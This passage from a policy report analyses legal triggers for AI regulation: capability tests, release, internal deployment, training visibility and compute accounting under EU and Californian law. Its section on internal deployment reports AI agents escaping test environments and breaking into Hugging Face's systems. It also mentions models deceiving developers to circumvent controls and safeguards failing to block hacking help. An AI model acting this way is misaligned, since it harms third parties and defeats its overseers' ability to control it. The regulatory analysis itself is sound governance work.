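Public weights partly solve this, because a government can do the testing itself, as AISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Besides the 70 short tasks, AISI had each model attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network ten times, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

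On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or for lack of persistence. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

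The computing cost was small. AISI estimates that one full attempt at the network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, or about $460 and $12 for ten attempts. Most of the expense is presumably in designing the tests and paying the experts, and a government can use the same tests and experts for the next model. Later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the open-weight Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models on hacking tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

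Such testing doesn't require information about how a model was trained, cooperation from its developer, or even an identifiable developer, so it would work as well on a volunteer network's model as on DeepSeek's. The results could help banks and hospitals estimate how long they have to prepare, support a designation by the European Commission, or give a legislature evidence that models below its compute threshold have become dangerous.

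Testing a model after its weights are public cannot replace a developer's own tests, because a bad result can no longer prevent release. It also cannot cover models that a company keeps private, or harm that occurs before release. AISI's July tests covered only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from them. If a model has no identifiable developer, a bad result cannot impose a duty on anyone.

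If a volunteer network published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, a government institute could test each one and track the model's abilities while the run continued. Early checkpoints would understate the finished model's abilities, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually come at the end. If each contributor held only part of the model and nobody published the whole, testers could not run it.

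### Whether any legislature has enacted one

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have not enacted a pure capability trigger, in which a specified test and pass mark determine who has duties. The three states use compute and revenue instead.

California's SB 53 considers capability only after a company is covered by the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. This approach suits a field where companies hold most of the expertise. But because each company writes its own capability thresholds, two developers with equally capable models can face different thresholds.

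The EU comes closest to a trigger based on evaluated capabilities. Under the AI Act, a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk even if its training compute was low, and Article 52 requires its provider to notify the European Commission. But in its FAQ, the Commission calls this condition the "compute threshold condition" and describes the duty to notify only for models that pass 10^25 operations. No official test shows whether a model below that figure qualifies. Evidence of capabilities matters mainly when the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk or when a provider argues for an exemption.

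The Commission could complete the trigger without a new law, because Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts adding benchmarks and indicators when these are necessary to keep up with the technology. If it adopted a test like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose and named a reference model, providers of models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could find out for themselves whether they had to notify the Commission.

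## Triggers based on release or deployment

A capability trigger works only if somebody runs a good test, whereas a release or deployment trigger applies when somebody offers the model to others or starts to use it. People in policy debates use "release" and "deployment" for four different events. It matters which one a law refers to, because outsiders can see only some of them and nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights.

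### Four events

A developer can publish a model's weights (its parameters) for others to download, or it can keep them on servers and offer the model as a service, letting customers send requests through a chatbot, an app or an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model).

The AI Act's definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, include the EU product law term "placing on the market". It means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for it. Publishing weights and selling a service can both qualify.

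Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before or without public release. Employees might use the model to write code, review contracts or help train the next one.

| Event | Who acts | Who can observe it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Whoever uploads the file | Anyone | No, once others have copies |
| Offering a service | The company running the model | Its customers, and everyone else if the offer is public | Yes, by ending access |
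| Placing on the EU market | The provider, usually the developer | Usually anyone, but some internal uses also count | A service can end, but copies of weights remain |
| Internal deployment | The developer | Its staff and any outsiders it admits | Yes, by shutting the model down |

Withdrawing a model does not undo the effects of releasing or deploying it. For example, a company that ends a service cannot take back the answers it has already sold, including any that another developer used to train a student model.

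A model may go through several of these events, months apart. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research. If a law imposed a duty at "deployment" without defining the word, the duty could have started on either date.

### Deployment in California

California's SB 53 does define deployment. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so a single outside customer is enough. The definition excludes access given mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate the model, which presumably exempts arrangements like METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer might also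 describe a large customer preview as an evaluation, and a court would then have to decide its primary purpose.

The transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers above the state's revenue threshold must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under their safety frameworks. They decide in those frameworks how much change counts as a substantial modification.

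Under SB 53, training compute determines which models are covered, and deployment determines when the developer must publish a transparency report. A company that releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, does not have to publish one, however many people use the model.

The state does not review the report before release either. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is reasonable for a service, which a company can correct or withdraw after outsiders have read the report, but weaker for published weights.

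### Market placement in the EU

Market placement plays a larger part in the EU, because a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only when it places the model on the market. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give nine examples of doing so. Most are ordinary releases, such as a download from a public repository, a cloud service, a mobile app or a copy installed on a customer's own computers. The ninth is a model that a company uses only in internal processes, if these are essential for a product or service it provides to others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

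The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it. The provider of any general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and keep technical documentation. A developer that releases its model under a genuinely open license may be exempt from the documentation requirement, unless the model has systemic risk.

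A developer that offers its model in the EU is a provider there, wherever it is based. If it clearly excludes the EU from distribution and another company sells a product containing the model there, the second company becomes the provider. This rule would be useful against a network with no legal address, since a business selling the network's model in Europe would take on the provider's duties.

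European duties can also begin before a model is placed on the market. Providers of models with systemic risk must give early notice and assess dangers throughout a model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pre-training run. It is much less clear how these duties apply to a company that never intends to release its model.

### Why release makes an attractive trigger

Anyone who wants the public to use a model has to tell the public about it, so a regulator can find the offer online without knowing how much compute the developer used. This is true whether the model was trained in one data center, in ten, or on the computers of a thousand volunteers.

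A release trigger also covers models that a compute threshold misses. A student model distilled with 3 × 10^24 operations is as visible in a public repository as a teacher trained with a hundred times more. The developer cannot easily avoid the trigger by changing its training method, though it could offer the model privately to a few customers who have reasons to keep it secret.

The drawback is that nearly every model gets released, so release alone cannot distinguish a small translation program from a model that can hack into a bank. A law based only on release would have to impose very light duties or place heavy ones on thousands of harmless models. The EU's duties for ordinary general-purpose models come close to this approach, but even they use 10^23 training operations as a rough lower limit.

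### Duties on hosts and service providers

A law could also place duties on the companies that distribute or run a model. Online repositories store most of the published weights that people download. A repository could record who uploaded a large model, refuse the upload until the developer attaches the required documents, and remove the file if a regulator finds it dangerous.

The AI Act does little of this. A repository that merely stores the file is not the provider, and it is probably not a "distributor" either. The Act uses that word for someone in the supply chain who makes an AI system available, and a bare file of weights is a model rather than a system. Duties under the Act for hosts of such files would probably need new legislation. (That is an inference from the definitions, and the guidelines do not discuss it.)

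Hosts could easily identify large models, but they should count parameters instead of gigabytes because compression changes file size. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the same model would take up 50 gigabytes, less than an uncompressed model with 30 billion. No size limit would cover a small distilled model with one dangerous skill. Removing a file also has little effect once people have copied it to other sites or started sharing it directly.

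Companies that run models for others are easier to regulate. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing weights does not spread a model's abilities to everyone at once, because running the model at scale takes specialized computers that few people can afford. Those computers are usually in large clusters, where a government can intervene. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, has the stated purpose of federal oversight of both development and deployment. It would let the Department of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment, according to Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026). Such an order could shut down a commercial service within hours, including one that another company had built on open weights.

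Duties on service providers would not reach private copies of a model. At two bytes per parameter, Pluralis-8B needs about 17 gigabytes of memory and fits on one high-end consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. Covenant-72B needs about 144 gigabytes, or six such cards. An attacker may not need to run a model at scale, since AISI's simulated network attack cost at most $46 per attempt. These duties would therefore be more effective against widespread misuse, such as mass fraud, than against one capable attacker.

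### When a volunteer network releases its model

A decentralized network may not have a launch date as a company does. Peers in the Covenant-72B run had full copies of the model from the beginning. These were useless at first, because an untrained model contains little more than random numbers. By the last round, up to 20 peers held a nearly finished model, though Lidin's team still had to fine-tune it.

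Under California's definition, giving the weights to these peers would probably not be deployment, since they received them mainly to develop the model. That purpose ends with training, but the peers keep their copies and can still use them. The statute does not address this change of purpose. If a court treated the peers as joint developers, they would not be third parties, and no deployment would occur until someone outside the group got the model. No network has come near the 10^26 operations that would make the statute apply.

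The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so the training copies probably don't count. A free upload by hobbyists might not count either, but they would have to show that it was not part of a commercial activity, and being free is not enough. This would be harder for Covenant-72B's peers to show because they received rewards through a blockchain.

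Any one of the peers could also upload the finished model without asking the others. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. An anonymous peer who contributed a twentieth of the computing in some rounds does not clearly fit that description. The coordinator might count as having developed the model, but it would not have released it. The regulator might therefore have no one to hold responsible, even though the release was public.

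Legislators could close this gap by defining release as the first time anyone outside the organizer's control can keep a full, working copy. The organizer would then have to meet its duties before recruiting peers, or at least before the model became useful. For a network like Covenant's, however, this would turn the release trigger into a rule about training, and like other such rules it would require knowing about the run in advance.

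### When nobody holds the whole model

An outside contributor to Pluralis-8B held only one of the model's seven stages, so they could not have published the model alone. Publishing it would have required either seven contributors with different stages to cooperate or one party to control machines in all seven, as Pluralis did.

The model can still be used without anyone assembling it. Each request passes through the seven stages in turn, each run on a different machine. If the public can send requests, the network is offering a service. The regulator can then look for whoever runs the website or collects the money, though a true peer-to-peer network might have no such person.

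Splitting the weights does have one advantage for a regulator. If everyone holding one of the seven stages deletes it, the other six are useless until somebody trains a replacement. An operator that keeps a stage to itself, as Pluralis did with the first and last, can therefore stop the model even after the public has started using it. That makes a split model more like a service than like published weights, as long as nobody has collected all the parts. (This is an inference from the design that Avraham and colleagues describe.)

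### Duties that begin too late

The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as having it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Neither a provider nor a regulator can do any of these to model weights that other people have copied to their own computers. If a test the day after release shows that an open model gives real help with a biological weapon, a regulator can warn hospitals and order hosting sites to delete the weights, but copies will remain available.

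Legislators can respond by making the duty apply earlier. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A milder rule might require developers to submit test results 30 days before they publish weights. Established companies could comply fairly easily because they plan their launches and have a reputation to protect.

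But a rule that imposes a waiting period before release gives up much of the advantage of a release trigger, which is that releases are public. To act beforehand, a regulator has to know who is about to publish what, and a developer that ignores the waiting period will have published the model before anyone notices. Fines may deter companies from doing this, but they cannot deter anonymous uploaders.

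AISI found that open models lag closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which gives regulators some warning. If this lag persists, companies will usually offer a dangerous ability as a service, which they can withdraw, before anyone publishes weights with the same ability. Regulators could test each new service and use the interval to prepare for an equally capable open model. They would lose this warning if the strongest model were open, and AISI's estimate covers only hacking.

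Late duties are also less of a concern when the model adds little to what people can already get. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve. Covenant-72B roughly matched a 2023 model, so its marginal risk would be low, but a model released this way in 2028 might add more.

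### Damage before release

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

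No release trigger would have applied to that model. Triggers based on releasing weights or selling a service rest on the assumption that a model is harmless while it stays inside the company. That assumption is reasonable for a program that only answers questions, but not for agents that can operate computers for days.

### Internal deployment as a trigger

One reply is to make internal deployment a trigger as well. California already regulates internal use, but only by companies that meet its compute and revenue thresholds. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" internally, though the statute does not define "extensively." The framework must also cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary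 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal use, but thinks it generally does. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". On that reading, a company triggers the Act when it gives its European staff an unreleased system. Apollo Research notes the main objection, which is that the relevant clause for general-purpose models, as distinct from systems built on them, mentions only placing on the market. A company might therefore argue that using a model internally does not trigger the Act.

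Pistillo also accepts two limits on his reading. The Act does not apply to a model or system that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and it arguably does not apply to research, testing and development before internal deployment. The second limit matters after the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. A trigger that began only when employees started using the model for ordinary work could have missed the incident, as a release trigger did.

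California's definition of catastrophic risk is broader, covering a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. Legislators who want a separate internal trigger could apply it when a developer first lets a model act on computers that have some connection to other systems, whether for work or for a test. Companies would object that this happens constantly during development, but their objection would be weaker if a single notice covered each model than if each occasion required a new filing.

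### Who would observe internal deployment

A developer can use its own model without customers, advertising or a public website, and running the model leaves much less physical evidence than training it. The regulator would depend mainly on the developer for information, and the developer may not know what its models are doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI had every technical means of monitoring them, but even honest reporting would not have helped a regulator much while the company itself misunderstood the problem.

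Victims may notice first, as Hugging Face did, but only after the damage has begun, and they may not know whose model caused it. Employees can also report what they see, and SB 53 provides for confidential handling of their reports. Employee reporting works best when the staff who notice something odd also realize that it is serious.

Incident reports are another source of evidence, but California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's systems without hurting or deceiving anyone would fall outside all four. Developers must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent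 danger.

Outside investigators can find out much more if the company lets them in. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They reported that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But they came after the event and at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company limited their review to 7–13 July, which was after the warning signs that Axios describes.

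METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such behavior, including whether particular training runs encouraged it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Investigators would need extensive access to the company's models and records, which SB 53's provisions on internal use do not give California. The Office of Emergency Services receives the developer's summaries, but it must restrict who reads them and cannot release them under the state's public records law, so outside researchers cannot check them.

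## What a regulator learns only before or during training

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that regulators need to know about some training runs before they finish, and that no trigger based on a finished model can give them that knowledge. Visibility of training, meaning a regulator's knowledge of a run before it starts or while it is under way, could provide:

- time to prepare tests for the model
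- security for the weights before anyone can steal them
- a chance to stop or delay the run
- knowledge of models that the developer never releases

A compute threshold is one way to decide which training runs developers must report, but a legislature could choose another. The benefits of visibility into training therefore support compute thresholds only if later triggers cannot provide them and a reporting rule works better with a threshold than without.

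### What early knowledge is good for

Good tests take months to design. METR's tasks proved too short for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a regulator that hears about a large run well before it ends can use the time to write longer ones. A later trigger, such as a duty to report a model's first internal use, could supply some of this time. It would have given testers about six months for GPT-4, because OpenAI's staff had the model that long before the public did. Knowing a run's compute also helps, because a run ten times larger than the last one probably needs harder tests. But compute predicts general ability better than it predicts any particular skill, and the developer's scores for its previous model would be useful too.

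Security requirements for a model's weights need to apply before training starts, because developers save copies throughout training and nobody can retrieve a stolen copy. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Protections installed during the delay will cover every saved copy, including months of copies that would be exposed if the company waited until release. A law could require such protections without a compute threshold, for example by making every company with a large AI research budget secure all its weights at all times. The regulator would then not need to know when a training run began.

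To stop a training run, a regulator must know about it in time, have the legal power to stop it, and have a reason to use that power. Under the kind of ban Barnett examines, the amount of compute is reason enough. A regulator that decides case by case needs evidence that the particular model will be dangerous. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think this approach is doomed because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. If they are right, a fixed compute limit has an advantage because it requires no prediction about the individual model, though it also stops harmless runs.

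Some models are never released, including the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. An internal-deployment trigger could cover them if it applied from the first test, but the regulator would depend on the developer to report that test. Notice of the training run provides a check on the developer's reporting, because a regulator that knows a run ended in March can ask in April what the company did with the model. Large developers train many small experimental models, so requiring notice only above a compute cutoff would keep the number of notices manageable.

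### Two duties to report training

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the American government this kind of visibility from October 2023 to January 2025. Its reporting duties covered planned runs as well as current ones, so the government could hear about models above the 10^26 threshold before any existed. This weakens Hooker's objection that no model in use had reached the threshold. The duties also applied whether or not a company intended to release the model. The order did not give the government power to block a run.

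The EU's notification rule, in Article 52 of the AI Act, is still in force. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or of learning that the model will cross it. The second condition matters more because it can require notice before the crossing. Suppose a company uses 40,000 A100 processors at their rated speed to train a model to 10^26 operations, which takes about 93 days. The model passes 10^25 on the tenth day, so under the first condition alone, notice could arrive as late as around day 24. With 100,000 processors three times as fast, training to 10^25 takes about 30 hours, so a developer that stopped there would finish training two weeks before that notice was due.

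The Commission therefore gets advance warning only if the two weeks start when the provider learns that it will cross the threshold. Most providers will know this from their budgets, but one that kept its plans open could argue that it learned late, and the Commission would need internal documents to show otherwise.

The Article 52 notice does not require the provider to wait for approval. It may not apply to a company that never intends to place its model on the EU market, since it is unclear whether such a company is a provider. Biden's order was clearer on this point because it applied to development.

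### Thresholds as a first filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* appeared the month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and questioned whether regulation should be based on compute. It defends thresholds as a way to find "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models lack but may soon develop, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so dangerous new abilities would probably appear first in the largest runs.

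Like Heim and Koessler, the article proposes using compute only to choose which models to test, and restricting only those that do badly on the tests. For example, legislators could set the threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount they expected GPT-5 to use. If tests found nothing dangerous in the GPT-5 generation, they could raise the threshold again.

The argument about small developers is that, without a filter such as a compute threshold, the government would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous. Many startups could not afford these tests, though OpenAI could. Transformer finds that other possible filters, such as the number of users, money spent on the model and its "demonstrated impact", are less closely related to a model's performance than compute is. Several also become known only after deployment, which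 it calls "too late to catch potential dangers".

This is a good argument against testing everything, but it depends on a threshold that rises as the frontier advances, since a fixed or falling one would eventually cover small companies too. The article doesn't discuss whether to raise or lower the threshold because it covers only where new abilities first appear. Some of the abilities it anticipated have since arrived, including the ability to help with known biological weapons, which Anthropic attributes to Claude Mythos 5.1. Legislators now have to deal with the spread of those abilities as well as the emergence of new ones.

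On decentralized training, the article calls secret training of a frontier model "vanishingly unlikely" because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government, with a good chance of being found out. This argument is persuasive for frontier runs but weaker for a run at the European threshold, which costs about $7 million. It also assumes that the government has asked about the training, since a company with no duty to report can keep its training secret without lying.

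Anthropic's delay in starting pre-training is an example. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the actual one. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A duty to report planned runs would have given the government both dates.

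### Proposals that reach into training

Anthropic's chief executive proposed such a duty on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a complete pause in AI development but says the industry must slow down. He lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower industry-wide pace.

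Some of the rules proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would apply during training. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The government could block internal training as well as commercial release, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as also suggesting that the government block the training of models that "reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety, so the trigger for stopping a run would be capability rather than compute.

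To enforce the speed limit, a regulator must also know when training ended. Amodei suggests that a company should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with exemptions for safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company checks whether it complies.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than its chief executive's essay. Tech Trenches reports that under a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model was about to cause harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI agrees with many of the essay's proposals but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, according to Common Dreams. He says the company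 could prove him wrong by supporting a bill that contains those proposals.

California's recommendations of 18 November go further in some respects. They would require independent safety testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment," in the words of the Governor of California. Wiblin explains that the state would license the evaluators and see their unredacted findings, and that companies would have to prove that they comply. If a company could not, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of developing further models. That would give the state a way to stop training without predicting what a run will produce.

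Companies would also report to the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report but did not mention the cap among the parts he listed. The recommendations are not yet law, and Wiblin notes that a statute passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

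| Arrangement | When the regulator learns of a run | Power to block training | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | While the company is planning it | None | Companies planning to train above 10^26 operations |
| Article 52, EU AI Act | Within two weeks of the provider learning that it will cross the threshold | None | Providers of models above 10^25 operations |
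| Amodei's principles | When training begins | Yes, held by the government | Companies at or near the frontier |
| California's recommendations | At every stage, through evaluators | Yes, through a court if compliance is unproven | Not settled |

The proposals from California and Anthropic's chief executive rely less on a model's total training compute than the older rules do. A law based on either would still need a way to decide which companies count as frontier developers, and compute is one option.

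### Accounting for a company's compute

California's quarterly reports would cover a company's entire computing power instead of the operations used to train one model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published the day before the state released its recommendations, gives a detailed plan for this kind of accounting. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI progress by limiting how much computing power companies devote to it, which requires a reliable record of how companies use that power.

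Each company would log every job on its processors, including the processor type, the hours used, the person responsible, and details such as the code and data. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since processors differ in speed, and sort the jobs by purpose. Work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, for example every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report.

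In an illustration by Dean and Larsen, a company normally devotes 66 percent of its compute to improving capabilities. Under pacing, that share falls to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of control. It suggested that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Publishing the safety work would discourage companies from hiding capability research in it.

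Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't affect this kind of accounting, provided the company logs every site. Suppose a company has 100,000 equivalent processors and reports that 20,000 of them work on capabilities, exactly the 20 percent allowed. If it also uses 20,000 processors at a partner firm for capabilities and leaves them out, the true share is 40,000 of 120,000, or a third, but the published report would still show 20 percent.

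Dean and Larsen call this problem "external compute" and count it among the attacks that worry them most. A company could do it without lying outright if it honestly believed that its partner's work was not its own. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not doing this, in documents where a false statement has legal consequences. An auditor could also compare the logs with invoices and chip purchases, but an auditor who sees only one company's books cannot find computers that never appear in them. A regulator would need a wider record of who owns and rents AI chips, which it would also need to find a hidden training run.

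### Visibility without a threshold

Critics of compute thresholds can reply that registration, embedded evaluators or whistleblowers would tell a regulator about training without any count of operations.

Registration is the easiest of these to write into law. New York will require its largest developers to file a statement before they develop a covered model. The state uses compute to decide which models are covered, but a legislature could instead require every company above a certain size to register. That would miss small companies with dangerous models. In SB 53 (text in AGORA), California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

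Evaluators working inside a company can learn far more than a regulator could from a registration form. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). A compute report would not have shown this, because METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of its own AI.

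This access depended on an invitation, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. The AI blogger thezvi thinks AI companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A METR employee told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reports. The state's recommendations address this by letting officials assign evaluators and revoke their licenses.

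Whistleblowers are most useful when a company hides something from both regulators and evaluators. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain dangers, but only companies that meet its compute test count as frontier developers. Staff at a company that doesn't meet the test would have no protection under that law, even if its small model were dangerous. The recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees, who may be most willing to talk.

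A legislature could combine all three without a threshold for individual models, but it would still need to choose which companies to cover, since no state has enough qualified evaluators for every developer. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators there narrowed their proposal in response to opposition. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold.

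### Whether any of this reaches a decentralized network

These arrangements work best for a company with an office, employees and a reputation. A network with a coordinator could register in much the same way, and Prime Intellect or Pluralis could have told a regulator about their runs before recruiting anyone. A network without a coordinator has nobody who could register it. The rules that Amodei proposes would not apply to either kind of network while its models stayed well behind the frontier.

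Compute accounting also works poorly for these networks. A network that exists only to train a model uses all its computing power to improve capabilities, so limiting that share to 20 percent would amount to a ban. Contributors might report their own machines, but many would be individuals or small firms that no auditor visits.

Evaluators have no office to work in, though they could join the network instead. Because Covenant-72B's peers all held full copies of the model, a government institute with one eligible machine could have applied to take part, and if accepted it could have tested the model throughout training. In a run like Pluralis-8B, the same institute would have received one stage out of seven and learned much less. (This possibility is an inference from the networks' designs, and no government is known to have tried it.)

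An institute that joined a Covenant-style network as a peer would have time to prepare tests and would know about the model even if nobody published it. It could not protect the weights, because every other peer would already have them, and withdrawing its own machine would not stop the run.

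## Developer-size tests and combined triggers, tried on five cases

Rules on registration, compute accounting and embedded evaluators must specify which companies they cover. A developer-size trigger covers any company whose revenue or research spending passes a set amount, whatever the company trains and wherever it trains it. Regulators can therefore identify the companies without examining any model.

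### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, whose 2024 essay predicted the fall of compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for this trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They propose aiming frontier AI law at large developers rather than at particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on general-purpose models counts, so a bank that builds a fraud detector would stay outside the law however much it spent on it. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could count spending on compute alone.

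Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute is becoming harder to define, a problem Epoch AI's list of uncounted compute also illustrates. They ask whether repeated work should count twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier copy, and whether the compute that serves customers counts as training if the model keeps learning while they use it. They also ask whether the law covers a cheap model below the threshold if its developer trained it using a more efficient design that a covered model invented. A legislature could answer each question, but different states might answer differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training around the answers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that rules leaving out repeated work and discarded branches would let developers omit substantial parts of their development.

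A yearly research budget already includes failed runs, synthetic data and experiments, so a test based on it avoids most of these questions. It raises others, such as how to divide the cost of a processor that serves customers by day and trains models at night.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that do not come from any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might run hundreds of small models in parallel, each far below a compute threshold. It might connect a model that is good at acting independently to another that knows a lot about pathogens. Duties on the whole company can address all of these dangers, which duties on single models can miss.

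They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because a drug that has already shipped does not become riskier when its maker's management gets worse. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank fails, which is why much of financial law applies to the institution. A widely used AI service is more like a bank's products, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

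Company-wide duties also remove the need to define when a model counts as new or substantially modified, a question California leaves partly to the developer. Under the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan favor, a developer might report at regular intervals on any major new capability in any of its systems, and report other major decisions as they happen.

They expect a size threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That seems right for the five to ten American companies they have in mind. But a fixed dollar threshold will also become outdated, since the number of companies spending $1 billion a year on AI will probably grow.

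### Two ways to escape a size trigger

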